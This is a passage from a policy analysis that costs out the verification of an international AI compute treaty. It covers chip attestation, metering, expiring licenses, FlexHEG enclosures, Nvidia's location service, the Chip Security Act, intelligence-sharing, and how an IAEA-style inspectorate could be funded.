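The service supports attestation only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which leaves out the roughly 4 million older Hopper chips, including the H100. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei would each have to supply an equivalent. Nvidia also determines on its own computers whether a chip passes, and China would be very unlikely to accept an American company's word in a treaty. The inspectorate would therefore have to run its own checking service, with reference values from every chipmaker.

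In a talk titled *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Onni Aarne of IAPS said that much of the technology exists but that nobody has standardized it. Common standards would help, because governments can't require a feature, or agree on one, until they can specify it precisely.

In principle, attestation could also show what software a chip is running without revealing the software itself. A developer could prove, for example, that a safety test had run or that a training run had stayed below a limit. Ansari found in April 2026 that the GPU technology for this did not yet support jobs spread over several GPUs. Training a large model takes thousands of GPUs.

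### Counting what a chip computes

On-chip metering would count the operations a chip performs and report a signed total. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for its operations, memory use and traffic with other chips. Reusing them would be the cheapest approach, but Ansari considers it the weakest against cheating because the counters are meant for debugging and are accessible to firmware.

A design by Petrie, which Ansari reviews, would build the meter into the chip itself. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, each controlling a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. With 10,000 blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors, the design would use at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5 percent. A proportional price increase would add about $155 to a $31,000 H100. The actual increase should be lower, because silicon is only part of the price.

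If metering added half a percent to an average chip price of $20,000, it would cost $100 per chip, or between $1.2 billion and $1.5 billion for all the AI chips sold in 2026. That is five or six times the cost of visiting 1,000 data centers four times a year. Metering would therefore be an expensive way to count chips, and it makes sense only if governments also want to know how the chips are used.

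Enforcing MIRI's training limit of 10²⁴ operations with Shavit's sampling method would take about 2,300 inspectors. If chips sent in signed totals of the operations they performed, inspectors could avoid most of their travel. But a total alone would not show whether a chip was training a model or answering customers' questions, since a busy chip performs many operations either way.

Software can help to identify AI training. Ansari cites classifiers that did so with 95 percent accuracy from power use, network traffic and similar data. If 1,000 data centers each ran 1,000 jobs a month, a 5 percent error rate would mislabel 50,000 jobs a month, too many for people to investigate. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against operators who try to fool them.

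Ansari classifies on-chip metering as needing R&D and cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop it. No one seems to have estimated the cost. If the work took 200 engineers at $500,000 each per year, it would cost $150 million to $400 million, or about $5 to $13 for each of the 30 million chips sold so far.

Limiting the connections between chips might achieve part of the same goal without a meter. Scher and Thiergart suggest linking chips in groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. Such a group could answer users' questions efficiently but could not efficiently join a large training run. They think this needs only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors could confirm it by looking at the cables. Ansari is more doubtful and rates restrictions built into the chips as speculative. Startups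 have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. A limit in the data center's own network, which Ansari rates as near-term, could still slow a forbidden run, but it would do little against a treaty violation small enough to fit inside one group.

### Licenses that expire

A chip could also require a current license, a signed message that allows a certain amount of use or a certain period of use. When the license ran out, the chip would stop or slow down until it received another. One proposal would cut an unlicensed GPU to 1 percent of its performance. Petrie's security blocks could enforce licenses as well as count operations.

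Licenses would save labor because stolen chips would stop working when their licenses ran out. Inspectors would need to notice only thefts of enough chips to complete a forbidden run before then. The table shows how many H100s, running at half their peak speed, it would take to reach MIRI's limit in that time. The last column gives the number of random checks needed for a 95 percent chance of detecting a theft of that size from a stock of 30 million chips.

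| License lasts | H100s needed | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 32 | 2.7 million |
| 30 days | 386 | 232,000 |
| 7 days | 1,650 | 54,000 |
| 1 day | 11,600 | 7,800 |

Shortening the license from a year to a month would cut the number of checks by more than 90 percent. But the owner of licensed chips could still use them for a forbidden run unless the licensing body also knew what the chips were doing.

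With short licenses, a fault at the licensing office could shut down every data center in the world. Whoever ran that office would also have power over other countries' economies. Some proposals would require a majority of an agreed group of governments to sign the licenses, but no one has a prototype of this. Ansari rates remote disabling as technically requiring R&D and politically speculative.

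Nvidia opposes building such features into chips in any form. In August 2025 it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

### A security processor in a sealed enclosure

The most ambitious design, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), puts a second, simpler processor next to the AI chip and encloses both in a casing that detects intrusion. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the second processor, which can count operations, record fingerprints of the training data and model weights, and enforce a license. If someone opens the casing, the device erases its keys or permanently disables the chip.

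One device would save the most labor because it would perform the functions of all the other features. It could show that a data center had no spare computing time for a secret training run, which inspectors would otherwise have to establish by checking logs and repeating computations. It could also avoid counting the same computation twice when many chips work together, which simple meters have trouble doing.

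FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and say strong physical protection could take several years. Ansari rates FlexHEG as requiring R&D and notes that no one has published how much the second processor would slow the AI chip down. If it slowed chips by 1 percent, the loss on $300 billion of yearly spending would be about $3 billion, more than the cost of visiting 10,000 data centers four times a year.

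Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one type of FlexHEG device in less than two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. Retrofitting would avoid waiting for a new generation of chips, but it would take about 4,400 person-years of labor, assuming 30 million chips in eight-chip servers and two hours of work per server. At $200 per chip, or 1 percent of an average price of $20,000, the devices would cost $6 billion. Spread over five years, that is $1.2 billion a year, about the same as keeping inspectors permanently at 550 large sites.

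It might be cheaper to monitor the cables into the building than to modify the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that copies a cluster's network traffic by splitting the light in its optical fibers, then records digital fingerprints of the traffic. Inspectors could later compare the fingerprints with what the operator said it had run. A demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and a data center would need far fewer devices than it has chips.

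### How long new hardware takes to spread

Ansari cites an estimate that a new chip feature takes 4 years to spread widely, on top of the 18 months to 4 years needed to develop it. If work had started in December 2026, metering or licensing would reach most chips between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

The industry's growth supports the four-year figure. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, chips sold in the latest year will make up about 60 percent of all the computing power ever sold. If every new chip had a given feature, chips with that feature would make up 84 percent of the total after two years and 97 percent after four.

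Inspectors would have to keep visiting chips sold without the feature until their owners scrapped them, or governments would have to pay for retrofits. The feature could arrive in mid-2028 at the earliest. If sales kept growing at the same rate, the total ever sold would rise from about 49 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to about 190 million by then, and all of those chips would lack it. Each year of delay would multiply that total. A few hundred of the older chips would be enough for a forbidden run at MIRI's limit.

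The table brings the estimates together. Location verification and attestation come out well ahead on cost and timing.

| Feature | Ansari's rating | Cost per chip | Work it could replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Near-term in software | Under $1 | Repeat counts |
| Attestation | Near-term with existing hardware | None on Nvidia's newest chips | Tests for swapped chips |
| On-chip metering | Requires R&D | Up to about $100 | Trips to read records of use |
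| Expiring licenses | Requires R&D; politically speculative | Shares the meter's silicon | Searches for small thefts |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D | $200 if it adds 1 percent | Most checks of use |

### What Nvidia ships and what Congress may require

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional service for keeping data centers running well, and said its GPUs had no tracking hardware. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the service for "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out GPUs, outside the United States. The service assesses a chip's location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

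The requirement covers some of the buyers who are hardest to trace. But the service ran on just over 100,000 GPUs when Nvidia announced it, less than 1.5 percent of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips it had sold by October 2025. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia had not specified a start date, which chips were covered or any penalty for companies that refused.

Congress may set security requirements for exported chips through the Chip Security Act. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the act and other chip bills on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach the bills to the annual defense bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century,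 so the act will probably become law, though the final text was not yet public on December 4.

The Chip Security Act might not reduce visits. Under the version that a House committee approved in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have a year to choose the mechanisms, and periodic on-site audits would qualify. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a company could move chips before the auditors came. The department could instead choose timed signals, which Newsroom America calls the toughest option in the bill.

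The act also does not require expiring licenses. According to *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by CAIS Action Fund, which campaigned for it, the text may not be read as requiring a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The act covers exported chips, but most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so an international inspectorate would need American data centers to use the same features.

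### Could a government defeat the features?

A determined government could probably defeat some of these features. Scher and Thiergart warn that the secret key is the main weakness of location verification. Current chips may not protect that key from a well-funded state with physical access to them.

One response is to identify chips by something harder to copy than a stored key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, describes a method that uses small physical differences between GPUs. It recognized up to 100 percent of the GPUs in small tests, but it would have to be extremely reliable to work on the whole stock. If it failed to recognize one chip in 10,000, a daily check of 30 million chips would raise 3,000 false alarms.

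Ansari argues that the features need only be tamper-evident, like the IAEA's seals, so that an inspector can find signs of interference. They don't have to be impossible to defeat. Ansari also distinguishes governments from companies and criminal groups, which have less money and skill. Features that a government could defeat might still stop a smuggler.

Tamper-evident casings would let inspectors detect cheating after the fact, because an operator can return a borrowed chip before a visit but can't undo a broken casing. Suppose 1,000 data centers have 10,000 chips each, and someone has altered 386 of them, enough to finish a training run at MIRI's limit in a month. If inspectors examined 77 random chips at each site once a year, they would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip, however the 386 were spread among the sites. At half an hour a chip, that would take about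 4,800 working days a year, about a quarter of the time needed to test 299 at each site. If inspectors recognized only half the altered chips, they would need to examine twice as many chips. Operators would also have to keep broken chips for inspection, or a cheater could report the altered ones as scrap.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* (2026) makes a similar argument about motives. Governments that stay in an agreement want to hide their cheating, so the system only has to make it a bad bet:

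chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

This argument is persuasive for a government that fears sanctions or wants the agreement to last. It is much weaker if a single forbidden training run could give a country a decisive advantage, because finding the altered chips six months later would not take the model away. It also fails against a government ready to cheat openly, as Iran did when it had the IAEA's cameras removed. Features that limit use, such as short-term licenses, would work better in both cases, but they are the furthest from being ready.

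### The visits that would remain

Inspectors would have to visit every site at least once to match its chips to the ledger, because an unregistered chip receives no signals. They would also have to keep visiting clusters of older chips and clusters whose owners refuse to connect to an outside network, as military users probably would. Nvidia plans to keep checking customers' sites in person even with its tracking software in place.

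Chip factories would need more attention. If a factory made chips with a flawed security feature, or left some off the ledger, no later signal would reveal it. Searches for undeclared chips would continue, though IAPS expects location data to help regulators decide where to send investigators.

Most of the savings would come from making fewer routine visits to declared data centers. Suppose inspectors made one surprise visit a year to each of the 500 largest sites and to a random third of another 500. Those roughly 670 visits would take about 60 inspectors at the IAEA's ratio of visits to inspectors, compared with 350 for four visits a year to every site. This would save about 73 million euros a year if headquarters costs stayed the same, or about 200 million if each avoided visit saved the IAEA's average cost per visit. Reference servers and the staff to follow up on chips that fail to report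 would offset perhaps 10 to 20 million of that.

Signals from chips could make an even bigger difference for small clusters. At the IAEA's average cost, visiting all 16,000 places with at least 16 H100-equivalents once a year would cost about 970 million euros. Using signals to check where their chips are would cost little more than doing so for 500 large sites, and inspectors could visit a random 5 percent for about 48 million euros. But inspectors would still not know what the clusters were computing.

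A country could also block the signals. The inspectorate would know within a day but would have to send people to find out why, so it would need spare inspectors, just as it would if a country disconnected its cameras.

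## Which costs fall outside the inspectorate's budget, and who would pay?

Visiting 1,000 data centers four times a year would cost an inspectorate about 242 million euros, but governments and companies would probably spend at least as much themselves. Intelligence agencies would do much of the search for hidden chips, national offices would keep the registries, and data-center staff would prepare for inspections and escort the inspectors. The inspectorate would also have to collect its own funding, which the IAEA has found hard to do. A fee of 16 to 20 euros on each new AI chip would cover the 242 million.

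### Who finds undeclared nuclear sites

Nuclear safeguards have failed mainly at undeclared sites. In 2023 Baker found no record of a state diverting a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to do so but never did.

Baker also examined the four states where the IAEA had investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In three, it investigated mainly or only because of tips from intelligence agencies. Western agencies told it about a reactor in Syria, which Israel had already bombed, and about three other suspected sites there. American tips led it to sites in North Korea. In Iran, tips led it to the first two undeclared facilities. Iran disclosed a third itself, reportedly after learning that Western intelligence had found it. The fourth state was Iraq, where the IAEA had special powers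 from the UN Security Council after the 1991 Gulf War.

The agency did not uncover the sites through its ordinary powers in any of the four cases. That is a small sample, and almost all of it involves states without an Additional Protocol. But even with the wider access that the protocol gives, inspectors have to know where to go, and the experts Baker consulted agreed that intelligence agencies were irreplaceable for that.

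The IAEA's regular budget for information analysis, 14.4 million euros in 2026, pays for people who study declarations, images and tips, but not for the spies, intercepted messages and military satellites that produced the tips. Intelligence budgets are mostly secret, so the full cost of detecting undeclared nuclear sites is unknown, but the safeguards budget certainly covers only part of it.

### What a search for hidden chips would need

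Chips would be harder to find than centrifuges in one respect. Enriching uranium scatters particles that inspectors can pick up by wiping a surface with a cloth, sometimes long after the work has stopped. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Once an operator has removed the servers, an empty room with good cooling and heavy cables is suspicious but proves little.

The best way to search depends on the size of the hidden cluster. With the newest hardware, 100,000 H100-equivalents need about 90 megawatts, so a grid operator would know about the site unless it generated its own power. Satellites could probably find it too. Analysts looking for enrichment plants already examine a building's size, its security and the heat it gives off, which shows up in infrared images or keeps snow from settling on the roof.

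Both methods would miss a much smaller cluster. About 386 H100s could reach MIRI's proposed training limit in a month. At the same power per H100-equivalent, they would need roughly 0.35 megawatts, about as much as a large supermarket. Many ordinary buildings use that much, and the inspectorate could not visit them all.

For small sites, investigators would therefore depend more on purchase records and information from people. Baker suggests monitoring sales of the equipment used to build data centers, and sales of materials and machines to chip factories. In one nuclear case, Syria bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that blocks radiation, and told the IAEA it was for hospital radiotherapy rooms. But the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration, and Syria stopped the deliveries after the suspected reactor was destroyed. Investigators could similarly use purchase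 records to question a company that bought transformers, liquid cooling and hundreds of server power supplies but declared no data center.

Whistleblowers could be cheap by comparison. Even a small cluster needs electricians, suppliers and engineers, and any of them might talk. The United States recently offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program, according to Liechtenstein's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), an Associated Press report. The full $20 million would pay the direct cost of about 900 inspection visits. One good informant could easily be worth more than that many visits to declared sites alone.

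Inspectors would need the right to enter a suspected building quickly. Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA usually gives 24 hours' notice. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would fill about 125 servers, and a crew removing one every ten minutes would finish in about 21 hours. A chip agreement would need much shorter notice, or a rule that let inspectors watch the exits as soon as they announced a visit.

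If five governments each assigned 50 people to the search, the labor would cost roughly $60 million a year, at the $240,000 per employee that the Congressional Budget Office assumed for the Chip Security Act. This excludes satellites and informants, which governments already pay for and would also use for other purposes.

### Would intelligence agencies share what they found?

No nuclear arms control treaty requires national agencies to share intelligence. Baker describes such sharing as voluntary, informal and inconsistent. An agency may withhold a finding because sharing it would expose an informant, or because its government is negotiating with the country concerned. An agency may also share only findings that embarrass a rival.

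The inspectorate would also have to check the intelligence it receives, because documents might be fake and the accused government can dismiss even genuine ones as disinformation. The IAEA therefore uses tips to decide where to look and tries to confirm them through its own inspections, satellite images and questions to the state. A chip inspectorate would need to do the same, so it would have to pay for some analysts of its own even if governments collected most of the intelligence.

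Rivalry would make this harder for chips than it has been for nuclear material. The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power and would have the strongest reasons to spy on each other. Either could send the inspectorate a weak tip to get foreign engineers into a competitor's data center. The inspectorate could require a second source before a surprise visit, but that would give a cheater more time.

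Governments also worry about information going the other way. Liechtenstein reports that Iran wrote to the IAEA about the American reward, stressing that the agency's work must stay confidential and that nobody should misuse information about Iran's nuclear program. An inspectorate that receives secrets from one government and inspects another will be suspected of leaking even if its staff never do.

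Satellite monitoring may be the easiest part to agree on. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, recalled that a ban on interfering with each side's remote monitoring was among the earliest and easiest points to settle. Nuclear treaties have also prohibited concealment, such as putting nets over mobile missiles. An AI agreement could forbid operators from hiding a data center's cooling equipment. This would cost almost nothing but would mainly help with monitoring large sites.

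### What inspections cost the people inspected

Nuclear operators may lose far more from inspections than the IAEA spends on them. If each facility loses two days of production a year, as Baker assumed, the industry loses about $2.2 billion, more than ten times the IAEA's yearly safeguards spending. The assumption has some basis, because a full inventory at a large facility can occupy up to ten inspectors for 7 to 14 days, and operators usually have to stop work during it. But reactors stop regularly for refueling anyway, and an operator who takes inventory then loses little or nothing to the inspection.

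Data centers could lose much less. Suppose a chip costs $20,000 and lasts four years, so an hour of its use is worth about 57 cents, not counting power or buildings. A full sample at each of 1,000 sites would take about 299,000 checks a year. If each check stopped one eight-chip server for an hour, operators would lose about $1.4 million a year. If each check stopped 100 chips for a day, as Baker very cautiously assumed, they would lose about $410 million. The inspection method therefore matters more than the number of visits. Reading serial numbers over the network while servers kept running would save companies far more than skipping one visit and opening racks on the others.

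Staff time is easier to estimate. If four employees each spent three days preparing for a visit and escorting the inspectors, 4,000 visits would take 48,000 working days, or about 226 full-time jobs. At $150,000 each, including overhead, that is $34 million a year. Companies that own many sites would pay most of it, but they already keep good inventories and would need less time to prepare. A university with one cluster might have to build an inventory system first.

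Governments would need offices to collect declarations, license sites and correct mistakes. Forty countries with ten employees each, at the same $240,000 per employee, would spend $96 million a year. That rate is based on American pay and is too high for most countries, but the United States and China would need far more than ten employees each. If national authorities also counted the chips at all 1,000 sites once a year, they would need about 160 inspectors. At the IAEA's spending per inspector, that would cost governments another 110 million euros. Some of this inspection spending would replace spending by the international inspectorate, so adding the two would count some visits twice.

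Governments would also pay to develop verification tools, and much of that spending would come before there was a treaty. Baker says they would need to research affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and set up a limited inspection system with legal powers they can extend quickly. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, and the IAEA inspected research reactors before it inspected whole nuclear industries. If five new tools cost $100 million each, the upper figure implied by Scher and Thiergart's "medium" rating, developing them over five years would cost $100 million a year.

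The search for hidden chips, operators' staff time, national offices and research come to about $290 million a year, excluding the cost of any downtime. Several of the inputs are guesses, and the total could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Still, an inspectorate's budget would probably cover less than half of the system's cost.

### Protecting trade secrets

Inspectors could see information that companies want to keep secret. The layout of a server hall can reveal how a developer connects its chips, and an inventory shows how much computing power a cloud company has left to sell. A ledger covering every large site would also be an attractive target for hackers.

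Nuclear treaties offer some inexpensive precautions. Under START I, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, the inspected side typically escorted inspectors, controlled their travel and supplied some of their equipment, which inspectors could check against objects with known properties. A data center could likewise lend inspectors its own scanners, so that no foreign scanner entered the building, and inspectors could test them on a few chips they had brought.

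History also gives some reason to think companies and governments would accept such visits. Nearly all states have told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. IAEA inspectors can do their work without learning most of the valuable research behind a centrifuge, and someone counting chips needs to know even less about what goes on inside them.

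Checking what chips compute is different, because the evidence may include training code or model weights. One leak might give a competitor a model that cost billions of dollars to develop, and no inspectorate with a budget of a few hundred million euros could compensate a company for that. Governments would have to design checks that never reveal these secrets to inspectors or accept that some companies would resist. Research on privacy is therefore an important part of the cost.

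### How the IAEA runs short of money

The IAEA can't levy taxes or sell its inspections, so it depends on governments paying their assessed shares on time. According to APLN, the only penalty for paying late is that a member more than two years in arrears loses its vote in the agency's governing bodies. A government can therefore pay a year late without penalty.

APLN traces flat budgets to the Geneva Group, in which the major Western contributors have worked since the 1960s to restrain the cost of international organizations. In the 1980s the group started to impose zero real growth, which let budgets rise only with prices. It later moved to zero nominal growth, which doesn't let them rise at all. If prices rose by 3.8 percent a year, the IAEA's planning figure, ten years of zero nominal growth would cut the real value of a budget by 31 percent. A chip inspectorate that began with enough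 money for 4,000 visits a year could then afford about 2,750, probably with many more chips to check.

In its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026), the European Union said the IAEA would probably need more money for safeguards because the amount of nuclear material keeps growing. It also said repeated zero-growth budgets were real cuts that could not continue without affecting the agency's work. It still supported the flat budget for 2027 to preserve consensus.

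Governments that consider a program vital often pay for it separately. For 2026, the IAEA listed 159.4 million euros of running costs across all its work that its regular budget did not cover, equal to 37 percent of its regular running budget. Voluntary money lets the agency do more, but donors can choose which projects to support. APLN warns that this can give them disproportionate influence over the agency's priorities and make it look less neutral.

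Late payment is the more urgent problem. The IAEA ran short of cash in 2023 and recovered in 2024 after member states responded. By November 2025 it again had a serious shortage, according to the European Union's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025), which said all EU members had paid in full. Members still owed 124.2 million euros when the agency's board reviewed the 2025 accounts in May 2026. That was nearly a third of the year's assessment, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026), which called the increase unprecedented.

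The IAEA used 99.8 percent of its regular budget in 2025, so it had almost no unspent money. In June 2026 it could cover its operations only until mid-August, and more than half its members had not yet paid, including some of the largest contributors (the European Union's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026)). The agency has proposed raising its reserve, the Working Capital Fund, to one-twelfth of the regular budget, or about 37 million euros, which would cover one month. Members owed 124.2 million euros, enough to cover more than three months.

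A lack of money can also stop chemical weapons inspections while the treaty behind them remains fully in force. According to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026), the OPCW is missing a quarter of its 83 million euro budget, largely because the United States has not paid its full contribution for 2026. Its director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff in November that it would pause operational activities in December. It may also have to stop destroying banned munitions in Syria.

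### State contributions

A chip inspectorate could charge governments, as the IAEA does. If each paid in proportion to the AI computing power on its territory, the United States would owe about three-quarters of a 242 million euro budget (182 million euros), and China about 36 million. This seems fair, since inspectors would do most of their work in those countries. But it would also let one government stop the inspections by withholding its payment, and a reserve of one-twelfth of the budget would last only 30 days.

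Sharing the cost by national income would spread the risk, but under MIRI's draft treaty the United States and China would together pay the whole cost at first. Taking away a late payer's vote would be a weak penalty in that case, because if either country lost its vote, the other would be left running the inspections alone and the agreement would probably collapse.

Governments may also be reluctant to pay. Baker wrote in 2023 that states were likely to accept less costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a relatively low priority, but that this might change as the risks became more pressing.

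### A fee per chip

Companies could pay instead, through a fee on every AI chip sold:

fee per chip = yearly budget ÷ chips sold in a year

Buyers probably received 12 to 15 million AI chips in 2026. The table gives the fee in euros for four of the inspection programs priced earlier. The last column shows what owners would pay if the inspectorate charged an annual fee for each of the roughly 30 million chips already sold.

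| Program | Yearly budget | Fee per new chip | Yearly fee per chip owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 sites, four visits | 73 million | 5–6 | 2.40 |
| 1,000 sites, four visits | 242 million | 16–20 | 8 |
| 550 consolidated sites with resident inspectors | 1.2 billion | 80–100 | 40 |
| 10,000 sites, four visits | 2.4 billion | 160–200 | 80 |

For the second program, the fee would add about 0.1 percent to the average $20,000 that buyers pay for a chip. If the fee also had to cover the $290 million of outside costs, it would be about 35 to 44 euros per chip, or 0.2 percent of the price.

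A flat fee of 18 euros per chip would add 0.4 percent to the price of a $5,000 TPU but only 0.06 percent to the price of a $31,000 H100. A fee based on computing power would be fairer and would come to about 8 euros for each H100-equivalent sold in 2026. But governments would have to agree on how to convert every new chip into H100-equivalents, and chipmakers would have a reason to dispute the formula.

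Revenue from sales would also rise and fall with the market. If sales fell by half, the inspectorate's income would too, but its workload wouldn't. A yearly fee on chips in the registry would be steadier. It would give owners a weak reason to leave chips out, but hiding 10,000 chips worth $200 million would save only 80,000 euros a year, so anyone who hid that many would almost certainly have another reason.

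The greatest advantage of a fee is that the inspectorate could enforce it. It could refuse to enter a chip in the ledger until the chipmaker had paid, and governments could ban data centers from installing unregistered chips. Payments would then never be a year late. This works only if chipmakers pay the inspectorate directly, because governments that collected the money could withhold it as easily as they withhold their dues.

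A few companies would pay nearly all of the fee that funds the inspectorate. Nvidia made roughly half the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, and the inspectorate would also depend on the company's sales records to judge whether the ledger was complete. Nvidia could lobby the U.S. government for a lower fee or a lighter inspection program. Chinese officials might object that American companies were paying the inspectors who visited Chinese data centers, even if the fee gave those companies no say.

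### Charges to data-center operators

Operators could pay for their own inspections. Divided equally among sites, the 242 million euros would come to 242,000 euros each. That is about 0.1 percent of the cost of the chips at a site with 10,000 of them, but more than 1 percent at a site with 1,000. Operators of small sites would have good reason to object, or to split their clusters until each part fell below the threshold. Charging per chip would avoid this and would be equivalent to the yearly fee on owners.

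Charging for each visit would threaten the inspectorate's independence more than a fixed annual charge would. The inspectorate would earn more by making more visits and, if it charged for follow-up checks, by finding faults. Operators would press for fewer visits to save money. If they could also choose among competing inspection firms, the strictest firm would lose customers. The inspectorate should therefore set each site's charge before the year begins and keep it the same however many visits the site receives.

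### Mixing the sources

Funding the inspectorate from two sources would make a sudden loss of income less damaging. In the estimate that separates fixed costs from visits, inspecting 1,000 sites would cost about 103 million euros a year for headquarters and 88 million for 4,000 visits. Governments could pay for headquarters, and a fee of 6 to 7 euros per new chip would cover the visits. Inspectors could still travel if a government paid late, and the registry and its analysts would still have money if chip sales fell.

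A reserve of six months' spending would add a one-time charge of 6 to 8 euros per chip. It would have covered a delay like the one the IAEA suffered in 2026, but it would not protect the inspectorate if the American government wanted inspections to end. That government would owe the largest contribution and could forbid the companies that sell most of the chips from paying the fee.
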